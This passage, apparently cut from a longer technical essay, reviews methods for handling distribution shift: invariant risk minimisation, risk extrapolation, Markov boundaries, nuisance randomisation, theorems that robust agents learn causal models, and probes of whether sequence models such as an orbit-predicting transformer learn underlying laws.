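They also say the invariant rule works well for all values of σ, which is misleading. If only σ² changes, the pooled rule has a mean squared error of (σ² + 225)/256, which is lower than the invariant rule's σ² whenever σ² is above 0.88. A rule can have the right weights in every environment and still be much less accurate than one that uses a spurious feature. Whether the invariant rule is worth using depends on how likely the relation between Y and X₂ is to stop holding.

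### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ, a set of features computed from the inputs, for which a single classifier w is the best one in every training environment. If R_e is the risk in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimise R_e(w∘Φ) in every training environment e

This is hard to solve directly, because checking each candidate Φ means finding the best classifier for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1, which fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

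minimise Σ_e { R_e(Φ) + λ [slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1]² } over Φ

If the slope is not zero in some environment, multiplying every prediction by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the error there, so the rule is not the best one for that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the example, the slope for a rule aX₁ + bX₂ is zero when

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

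Two environments are enough here to identify the invariant rule. A single environment gives one equation with infinitely many solutions, including that environment's regression on both features. With a second value of σ², the bracket and b² must both be zero, so b is 0 and a is either 0 or 1. Setting a to 0 means always predicting zero, which doubles the error, so IRM chooses a = 1.

### Risk extrapolation

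*Invariant Risk Minimization* also introduced a test with coloured handwritten digits. The label records whether a digit is 5 or above, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no rule based on shape can be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Colour matches the label in 80 per cent of images in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test environment.

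*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a different criterion for such problems, which is that a rule should have the same risk in every training environment. The colour rule has error rates of 20 and 10 per cent in training, while the shape rule has 25 per cent in both. Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) penalises the difference:

minimise Σ_e R_e + β × (variance of the risks R_e)

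If β is large enough, V-REx selects the shape rule even though that rule makes more errors in both training environments. The rationale is that an error rate that rises from 10 to 20 per cent between two environments may rise further in a more extreme one. A second version, MM-REx, minimises this extrapolated risk directly. It calculates the risk as the largest weighted sum of the training risks, where the weights add up to 1 and can be negative down to a set limit. Here, weights of 2 and −1 give an extrapolated error rate of 2 × 20 − 10 = 30 per cent. Group DRO does not allow negative weights, so it only protects against mixtures of the training environments.

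| Training method | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy with colours reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |

IRM and both versions of risk extrapolation clearly learned to rely mostly on shape. However, the researchers tuned some of the methods on the test set, which developers cannot do when they don't know how conditions will change.

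Equal risks are also the wrong criterion for the X₁ and X₂ example. The risk of a rule aX₁ + bX₂ there is

σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²

This is the same for different values of σ² only if a is 0 and b is 1, so requiring exactly equal risks selects the rule that relies entirely on the spurious feature. That rule has an error of 1 in both environments, while the invariant rule has errors of 10 and 20 because Y is noisier in the second. The paper acknowledges that risk extrapolation performs poorly when the noise in Y varies between environments.

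IRM has the opposite weakness. Under pure covariate shift, P(Y | X) is the same everywhere, so IRM does not favour one feature over another. When the researchers added covariate shift to the coloured digits, V-REx did better than IRM in all three versions of the task, but V-REx was hard to tune. The researchers tried 340 random settings in each version at a high level of covariate shift. V-REx beat random guessing in only 4.4, 23.7 and 2.0 per cent of the trials, and IRM never did.

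### Too few environments

Two environments may not be enough when there are several spurious features. Suppose a classifier has scores for an animal's build, the ground and the sky, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The table gives the average scores for cows, and the averages for camels have the opposite sign.

| | Build | Ground | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
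| Training environment 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| New environment | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The ground and the sky each relate differently to the animal in the two training environments, but the sum of their scores averages 2 for cows in both, so this sum appears invariant in the training data. The rule "cow if build + ground + sky is positive" is right 96 per cent of the time in training, compared with 84 per cent for build alone, so IRM selects it. ERM on the pooled data selects the same rule. In the new environment, the rule is right only 28 per cent of the time.

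A third training environment would show that this combination is not invariant, unless the sum averaged 2 there too. But in a linear problem with m environments, a combination of spurious features has to meet only m conditions to look invariant, and such a combination generally exists if there are at least m spurious features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) raises this objection to IRM.

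Arjovsky and colleagues' own theorem for linear problems similarly requires about d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of features and r is the number of independent combinations of them that the representation keeps. With 100 features and 10 combinations, that is 100 environments. They call this pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they could not prove a comparable guarantee for nonlinear models such as neural networks. The environments must also have different distributions while preserving the invariant relation. Splitting one dataset at random adds no information because both parts have the same distribution, and splitting it by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariant relation.

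### Comparisons with well-tuned ERM

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested nine methods on seven datasets, each with several environments. Its test suite, DomainBed, gives every method the same network designs and the same procedures for choosing settings. Under these conditions, carefully implemented empirical risk minimization (ERM) performed as well as the best specialized methods.

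The risk extrapolation paper later reported results for V-REx on four of the datasets, with settings chosen using held-out data from the training environments. On coloured digits, ERM scored 52.0 per cent, IRM 51.8 and V-REx 52.1. On the other three datasets, the three methods scored within 1.4 percentage points of each other.

The result for coloured digits depends heavily on the choice of settings. On held-out data from the training environments, the colour rule is right 85 per cent of the time and the shape rule at most 75 per cent. A developer who chooses λ or β by accuracy on those data will therefore choose a value that lets the model use colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it comes with a way of choosing its settings.

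Salaudeen and colleagues found that most leading benchmarks are probably unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations, which weakens DomainBed as evidence that invariance is useless in general.

### Causal features or all features

If causal relations are more stable than others, a model should do better on shifted data when it uses only the causes of the target. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024). According to *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of 16 tabular datasets by their probable causal relation to the target. Models that used all the features did better overall than models that used only the causal ones, on both matched and shifted data.

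Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on datasets covering topics such as income, food stamps and hospital readmission. "Arguably causal" features include those that probably affect the target but might also be affected by it. The table gives average percentage accuracy on shifted data.

| Training method | Causal features | Causal and arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
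| Neural network, ERM | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Neural network, group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Neural network, IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Neural network, V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Using only the clearly causal features gave the worst result for every method. Adding the remaining, non-causal features to the arguably causal ones made much less difference and lowered accuracy for three of the five methods. Nastl and Hardt chose the causal group conservatively, so it probably leaves out some real causes. The results are therefore better evidence against discarding plausible causes than for using every feature.

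The low scores for IRM and V-REx should also be read with caution, because they are averages over randomly chosen settings. After tuning on five of the datasets, a neural network trained by ERM reached 80.9 per cent accuracy on shifted data, compared with 79.6 for group DRO and 65.5 for IRM. But on the income and food-stamp data, IRM's accuracy was the same to two decimal places in all five runs, as it would be if the model gave everyone the same answer, so its low average may partly reflect failed training.

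### When the hidden confounder shifts

Reddy and colleagues attribute the poor results of invariant methods to hidden confounders. If a latent variable U affects both X and Y, a shift in U can change P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) at once, as with the weather in the two towns. Only the relation between X and Y conditional on U stays the same.

They demonstrate the problem with an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. A simplified version uses equations from another of their simulations:

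X = 0.3U + noise with variance 1

Y = X − 2U

Suppose U is −2 throughout the first environment and 2 throughout the second. Then Y = X + 4 in the first and Y = X − 4 in the second, so Y rises by 1 for each unit of X in both. But on average X is higher in the second environment and Y is much lower, so a line fitted to the pooled data has a slope of −0.76. IRM looks for one line that is best in both environments, but no such line exists here.

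In the original experiment, Reddy and colleagues compared four linear regressions on new environments:

- With X alone, the regression learned that Y falls as X rises. IRM, V-REx and group DRO behaved similarly.
- With summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and standard deviation, the regression recovered the correct upward slope.
- With a proxy for U, it made better predictions in new environments.
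- With U itself, it achieved the lowest possible error.

The simplified example shows why the summary statistics help. The mean of X in each environment is 0.3U, so a regression on X and this mean learns the rule

Y = X − 6.67 × (mean of X)

In a new environment where U is 4, the mean of X is 1.2, and the rule correctly gives Y = X − 8. The model has learned a different relation for each environment, and unlabelled inputs are enough to select the right one for a new environment. But this works only if nothing except U changes the mean of X. If a recalibrated instrument added 1 to every value of X, the rule would wrongly treat the shift as a change in U.

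A proxy can provide information about U for each case. In another simulation, Reddy and colleagues added up to 20 features that were each equal to 0.1U plus noise. None of these features affected Y, but the model's error in new environments fell as more were added. A single noisy proxy contains little information about U, but combining many cancels out much of the noise. This could explain why non-causal features help on real data. A proxy is useful only while its relation to U remains stable, so a feature that helps under one shift may mislead the model under another.

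The evidence that hidden confounders explain the results on real data is weaker. Reddy and colleagues found all four kinds of distributional change in eight datasets, but P(Y | X) could change without any confounder, for example if the rules for food stamps changed. Their estimates of the change in P(Y | X) are also implausible. They measure it by how much information the environment adds about the target once the features are known, and report values of about 2 for seven datasets, but a yes-or-no target, such as whether a household received food stamps, cannot carry more than 1 bit.

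Their theoretical argument for learning environment-specific relations also has a gap. The proof combines two inequalities that can both hold only if the features carry as much information about the target in the pooled data as they do within each environment. In the Simpson's paradox example, the features carry much more within each environment, so the inequalities cannot both hold. The example still supports their practical advice on its own.

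### Markov boundaries

Extra features can make predictions worse even when there is no distribution shift. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, using the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting the target. The boundary consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the X₁ and X₂ example, the boundary of Y contains both features, so it is not limited to invariant ones.

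The full table contains the same information as the boundary, but a model has to learn from limited data that the other features are redundant. For ordinary linear regression with p Gaussian features, n training cases and noise variance σ², this learning adds an average error of

σ²p / (n − p − 1)

With 1,000 cases and a noise variance of 1, this comes to 0.02 for 20 features, 0.25 for 200 and 4.0 for 800.

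Wan and colleagues generated 3,450 prediction tasks with 40 to 1,000 features from known causal graphs. Giving a model only the true boundary reduced its typical error by the following median amounts:

| Model | Median reduction in error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression (linear, penalises large weights) | 35 |
| Neural network | 24 |
| TabICL (a foundation model for tables) | 18 |
| TabPFN | 12 |
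| XGBoost | 4 |
| LASSO (linear, sets many weights to zero) | 2 |

XGBoost and LASSO gained little because they already select features during training.

In practice, nobody knows the true boundary, and using an estimate worked much less well. One of the three estimation methods finished only 9.4 per cent of the tasks with 80 features and none with 100. The other two reached 200 features, but knowing the true boundary helped most above 200. At 200 features, the better of these two methods helped ridge regression on 98.9 per cent of tasks but TabPFN on only 37.4 per cent.

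Leaving out a feature in the boundary usually harms prediction more than including a redundant one, because the error from a redundant feature shrinks as the training set grows, while the error from a missing one remains. Standard estimation methods often select too few features because they are designed to recover the causal graph, not to predict well. With TabPFN, a selection of features was likely to predict better than the full set only once it contained roughly 80 per cent of the boundary.

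These tasks are all synthetic, and the same causal graph generated the training and test data. The results therefore support removing redundant features from wide tables, but they do not show which features will remain reliable after a shift.

### Where invariance still has an advantage

In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) sets two requirements for a useful assumption about distribution shift. It must be approximately true in real problems, and strong enough to improve predictions when it holds. Invariance meets both requirements in some settings.

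A change in the hidden variable U causes pure covariate shift if U affects only X and X affects Y, and pure label shift if U affects only Y and Y affects X. Reddy and colleagues accept that methods built for these shifts are sound in such cases. The proofs for risk extrapolation similarly assume that the data include all direct causes of Y and that the environments differ only through interventions on the features.

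Invariance also helps when a spurious correlation may reverse or someone may tamper with a feature, as the loan applicants did by changing their shoes. On the coloured digits, IRM and V-REx were about 16 percentage points less accurate than ERM in training, but about 50 points more accurate when the colours reversed. V-REx also did better than ERM and IRM on two simulated control tasks with added spurious features.

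### Randomising a known nuisance

Developers who can name the misleading variable may not need several environments. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, call such a variable a nuisance, z. They assume that environments differ only in how the nuisance depends on the label:

P_e(y, z, x) = P(y) P_e(z | y) P(x | y, z)

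Nuisance randomisation replaces the middle factor with a distribution of z that does not depend on y. Developers can do this by generating new examples or by giving each existing example the weight

P(y) / P_train(y | z)

Suppose half the animals are cows, and nine in ten animals of each species stand on their usual ground. A cow on grass then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a cow on sand gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. In the weighted data, knowing the ground alone does not help predict the species.

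This is not always enough, because a feature can mix the label and the nuisance. Suppose the inputs are

x₁ = y − z + noise

x₂ = y + z + noise

and x₂ is less noisy. The best rule on the randomised data then gives x₂ more weight than x₁, so z does not cancel out and still affects the prediction. If z later becomes strongly correlated with y in the opposite direction, the rule can do worse than a guess that ignores the inputs. The sum x₁ + x₂ avoids this because it does not contain z.

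Puli and colleagues therefore also require that the nuisance provide no further information about the label in the randomised data once the model's representation of the inputs is known. They prove that predicting from any such representation is at least as good as guessing without the inputs, however the nuisance and the label are related in the new environment. The most informative of these representations also gives the best predictions among them in every such environment.

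They applied the method to pneumonia in chest X-rays, treating the parts of the image outside the lungs as the nuisance, and report that the models could predict pneumonia despite strong spurious correlations. This choice of nuisance requires no record of the hospital or scanner. The method also goes further than cropping the image to the lungs, because the condition discourages the model from using signs of the hospital inside the lungs that match those outside.

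The guarantee covers only the nuisance the developers named, and it assumes that P(y) and P(x | y, z) stay the same. As with other forms of importance weighting, the training data must also cover every relevant case, here every combination of label and nuisance.

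## Does good prediction show that a model has learned the underlying causes?

Invariant methods use an assumption about causes to look for a predictor that still works after a shift. Richens and Everitt (2024) reason in the opposite direction in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They prove that a system that decides well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process behind the data.

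### Low regret under every local intervention

Richens and Everitt consider a system that receives some observations and makes a decision. The decision earns a payoff that also depends on the environment. Prediction is a special case, in which the decision is a guess and the payoff is the loss with its sign reversed. The system's regret is what it loses on average by not deciding as well as possible:

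regret = expected payoff of the best rule − expected payoff of the system's rule

The shifts are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Examples include fixing a light in the "on" position and adding 10 to every instrument reading. Mixtures, in which one of several local interventions is chosen at random, also count. Richens and Everitt chose this class because defining these interventions doesn't require knowing the causal graph. Making Y depend on X, by contrast, would create a loop if Y already affected X.

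The system is told which intervention has taken place but cannot retrain. Being told makes its task easier, so it would need at least the same knowledge to handle unannounced shifts.

If the system has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff, including latent ones. If its regret is at most δ, its decisions determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The approximate graph may leave out weak causal links, but it contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximate causal model can find low-regret decisions.

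### How a change of decision reveals a cause

The proof involves finding the point at which the best decision changes. The two machines with lights X and Y, which we cannot tell apart by observation, illustrate this. In the copying machine, X controls Y, and in the hidden-coin machine, a hidden coin sets both.

Suppose a player who cannot see the lights has to guess whether Y is on. A correct "on" earns 3 points, a correct "off" earns 1, and a wrong guess earns nothing. The experimenter switches X on with probability q and otherwise forces Y off, and the player knows q. Write p for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). Y is then on with probability qp, so guessing "on" earns 3qp points on average and guessing "off" earns 1 − qp. The two are equal when

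q = 1 / (4p)

A player with zero regret therefore switches from "off" to "on" at q = 0.28 in the copying machine, where p is 0.9, and at q = 0.5 in the hidden-coin machine, where p is 0.5. Someone who knows the scoring rule and sees only the guesses can calculate p from the value of q at which the player switches.

The onlooker can find the effect of switching X off in a similar way, by forcing Y on in the remaining trials. This gives a probability of 0.1 for the copying machine and again 0.5 for the hidden-coin machine, so X affects Y only in the copying machine. In the general proof, Richens and Everitt first recover the probabilities for the variables that directly affect the payoff, then work backwards to their causes.

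A player with some regret may flip a little too early or too late. If the player's regret is at most 0.1 points, the onlooker's estimate of p lies between 0.82 and 1 for the copying machine and between 0.45 and 0.56 for the hidden-coin machine, so the onlooker can still tell the machines apart. If the regret can be as high as 0.5 points, the two ranges overlap and the onlooker may be unable to tell which machine it is.

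Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which affected the other. They allowed the simulated decision-maker a regret of up to 30 per cent of the difference between the expected payoffs of its two options before the shift. The method still found the right direction of causation about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers did not train a network to make the decisions. They calculated the best decision in each case and chose at random whenever the worse option was within the permitted regret. The simulation therefore shows that imperfect decisions can reveal causes, but it is not evidence about what training produces.

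### How much the theorem assumes

The theorem covers "almost all" tasks, in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. Exceptions occur only when a task's parameters are finely balanced. For instance, a variable might change how widely the payoff varies but not its average, and so never affect the best decision. The theorem also excludes tasks where the same decision is best in every environment, since a system could do those well without knowing anything about the environment.

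A more restrictive assumption is that decisions do not affect the environment. It holds for a classifier whose labels nobody acts on, but not for a robot or for the lender whose applicants changed their shoes. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof.

The strongest requirement is low regret under local interventions on every relevant variable, including those the system never observes. In the shop example, these would include interventions on the weather as well as on clothing. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To decide well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

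Accuracy on one distribution is much weaker evidence of causal knowledge than success under every local intervention. Success on several shifted test sets also falls far short of that standard, and the theorem does not establish how much a system must know to handle only a few shifts. The theorem is therefore compatible with the finding that models using all the features in a table often do better on real shifts than models using only the causal features.

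The theorem also does not imply that training can produce such a system. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not identify the causal model, no learning method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts. They consider a classifier trained on unlimited examples of features and labels, where the labels cause the features. The joint distribution does not in general reveal that direction, so the data are not enough to identify the causal model. Further assumptions could make it identifiable, and so in principle could unlabelled data from the shifted environments.

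Here, a system "has learned" a causal model if someone could reconstruct that model from the system's decisions under many interventions. A network could meet this condition without any internal component that resembles a causal graph.

### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents whose actions do change the environment. These agents face many goals instead of many shifts. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of these transition probabilities.

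A goal may consist of several sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy, meaning the rule that selects its actions, then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

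The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two incompatible sub-goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with probability P, and a robot can commit to the door opening either at most k times in 100 pulls or more than k times. "More than k" is the better choice when k is low, and "at most k" is better when k is high. If the robot switches between them at around k = 30, we can infer that P is about 0.3.

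Greater goal depth can make up for a low success rate. If the probability P is 0.5, an agent that performs as well as possible on goals of depth 51 gives an error of at most 0.1. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same limit at depth 501. The limit is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, the limit for the best possible agent at depth 51 is 0.02, twice P, so the agent need not know how rare the event is.

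The result does not extend to agents whose goals depend only on the outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption that the failure rate is limited for every goal. Even so, the average error of the recovered world model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. In this small environment, a low average failure rate was enough to recover the model with decreasing error.

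A world model of this kind contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. Suppose each state consists of two variables that change at the same time, and one affects the other. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but generally not to determine which variable affects which. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. They also assume that the agent observes the whole state, so what an agent must learn about latent variables to pursue many goals remains an open question.

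### Testing what a sequence model carries over to new tasks

The theorems assume systems that meet demanding standards in many situations. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that had met only one standard, accurately predicting the next item in a sequence. The paper draws a comparison with the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of gravitation that also applied to other problems.

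Vafa and colleagues use an inductive bias probe to find out which kind of knowledge a network has. They give the network a little information about a new task and examine how it generalises, which should reveal its inductive bias.

One of their tests concerns a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each record lists its moves, which are left, right or stay. "Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3, so they lead to the same state. The researchers give each position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled records, and let it label others. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels. The probe has two measures:

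- *Respecting state* is the probability that the network gives two records the same label when they end in the same state.
- *Distinguishing state* is 1 minus the probability that it gives two records the same label when they end in different states.

A network that labelled every record 0 would score perfectly on respecting state but would not distinguish between states at all, so both measures are necessary. Because random labels often agree by chance, the researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They do not score the labels as right or wrong, because the data do not determine the label of a position missing from the 100 examples.

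The second test used the game Othello, in which the state is the arrangement of pieces on 64 squares. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network to predict the next move in each setting. The networks' top predictions were legal moves 100 per cent of the time on the line and 99.2 to 99.9 per cent in Othello.

| Network | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
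|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The transformer is the design behind most large language models. In Othello, a transformer that had not been trained on any games scored 0.71 for respecting state, about the same as the trained one, and 0.84 for distinguishing between states, higher than the trained one. In the line task, training raised the transformer's score for respecting state from 0.27 to 0.48 but lowered the one for distinguishing between states from 0.74 to 0.68.

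Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping together states that allow the same next moves. On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, and different Othello boards can also have the same legal moves. The probe supports this explanation. The trained transformer scored 0.63 for distinguishing between boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves. All five networks showed a difference in this direction in both settings. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, its incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the real board.

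The networks in these results may still have represented the board. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside another network trained on Othello. When they edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, even when that board could not have occurred in the training games. A network can represent the board without using that representation to generalise from 100 examples, much as an image network can represent a bird without its last layer using that information.

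Vafa and colleagues also found that training on games was useful. They fine-tuned the networks to answer other questions about the board, such as which colour had more pieces. The transformer trained on games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without that training.

The paper's tables do not support its claim that networks with better probe scores did better on these questions. It combines the two measures, R for respecting and D for distinguishing, into the ratio R / (1 − D), and reports only the absolute value of the ratio's correlation with accuracy, which is 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 for the three questions. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks, five trained on games and five not, gives essentially the same values, but negative. One untrained network with an extremely high ratio and low accuracy accounts for much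 of the negative correlation. The probe does measure how a network generalises from a few examples, but these figures give no reason to expect a high score to mean better performance on new tasks.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravitation

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million records of planets moving around a sun. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

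In Newtonian mechanics, the state is the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

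F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find what law the predictions followed. In five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it was applied to a simple method that had the true state as its input.

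Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that its predictions did not follow any simple formula. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and a search for a formula will return one even when the predictions don't follow any.

The test is also complicated by a latent variable, the planet's mass. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move. In the simulation, the path did not depend on the planet's mass at all, so the transformer could not have learned the planets' masses from their orbits, although the force depends on them. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two known values of the force from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so only the effect of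 distance remained to be worked out. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose movements depend on both masses. It did no better on the probe, and the search returned a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the force at ten of them. They asked the models to fill in the missing values but did not tell them that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Newer models have since replaced all three, and five solar systems are too few to support a general conclusion.

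### How a different design led to forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the transformer failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up, and identifies three design choices that matter.

The first is how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by its own random list of numbers, or embedding, so the network had to learn from the data which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues found that, in the trained network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its embedding had an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. The force depends on distance, which the network can hardly calculate without accurate positions.

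In experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in this learned map, measured as 1 − R², followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem.

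Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that they worked less well than intervals. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up when a network repeatedly uses its own predictions as inputs. Small early errors can grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or leaves the solar system. Their second design choice was therefore to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than intervals at every training set size they tried.

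This still did not produce a representation of force. The third choice was to limit how many past positions the network could use. For a short time step Δ, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + Δ² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A network given only two positions can improve on a straight line only by calculating something equivalent to this pull. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

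Liu and colleagues looked for both kinds of quantity inside their networks and reported these approximate R² values for the best linear readout.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues say this is because the ellipse draws on many points, which makes it less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between these networks by accuracy on matched data would therefore pick the one with the weaker representation of force.

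The two methods would give different predictions if a passing body knocked the planet onto a new orbit. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions could predict correctly again as soon as both positions came from after the knock. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would be fitting a mixture of two orbits until all 100 came from the new orbit. Undisturbed orbits include no such cases, so training on them cannot favour a network for recovering quickly. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had learned the mechanism would generalise much further.

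Liu and colleagues also use a different kind of evidence from Vafa and colleagues. A linear readout shows that a network's internal values contain information about the force, but not that the network would use that information on a new task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the readout could not have discovered an unknown law, because the researcher must specify the quantity in advance.

They had also simplified the problem by giving every sun the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the sun's mass varied between 0.5 and 5 times our own sun's. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its sun attracts it, so they would not determine the next position. Estimating the pull would require a third position. The success with two positions therefore depends partly on having removed a latent variable, the sun's mass, from the original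 experiment.

### Whether this counts as learning from data

Liu and colleagues built into their network the assumptions that nearby places are similar, that inputs may be slightly wrong, and that the future depends on the recent past, but they did not give it a formula for gravitation. These assumptions apply to many physical systems and are far weaker than those in some earlier work. For example, Vafa and colleagues mention a study by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data with a network whose design already included Newton's laws of motion. By the no-free-lunch theorem, any learner needs some inductive bias to learn from data, so having one doesn't show that a network failed to do so.

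The limit of two positions is harder to regard as neutral, because Liu and colleagues chose it knowing that Newton's law of motion relates each position to the previous two. They would not have arrived at it by optimising the training objective, since more positions gave better predictions. Like the penalty in invariant risk minimisation, the limit makes a model somewhat less accurate on the training distribution.

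Still, the orbits contained information about the force. Anyone can calculate a planet's acceleration from three successive positions, and over many orbits it follows the inverse-square law. The ordinary training objective did not require the network to represent the force precisely. With the two machines, however, no design choice could make it possible to tell from their observations which one has a hidden coin. A short context can direct a network towards a regularity that is present in its data, but someone who used it to assume that one light controls the other would be supplying an answer that the data do not contain.

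## Do larger models and more varied data remove the problem?

A developer whose model relies on a spurious correlation may train a larger model on more varied data, since both changes usually improve predictions. The online forum post that supplied the ice-cream figures argues that this may not be enough. The post dates from the time of GPT-3, an early large language model, and DALL-E 2, an image generator. When someone asked DALL-E 2 for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, eight of its ten pictures had a red sign. The post suggests that the cause may have been a correlation in the training data, where almost all stop signs are red.

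### The argument against relying on scale

The argument has four premises:

1. *Offline ERM.* Developers collect a fixed dataset, such as text from the web, and train a model to predict it with as little error as possible. The model does not act during this training.
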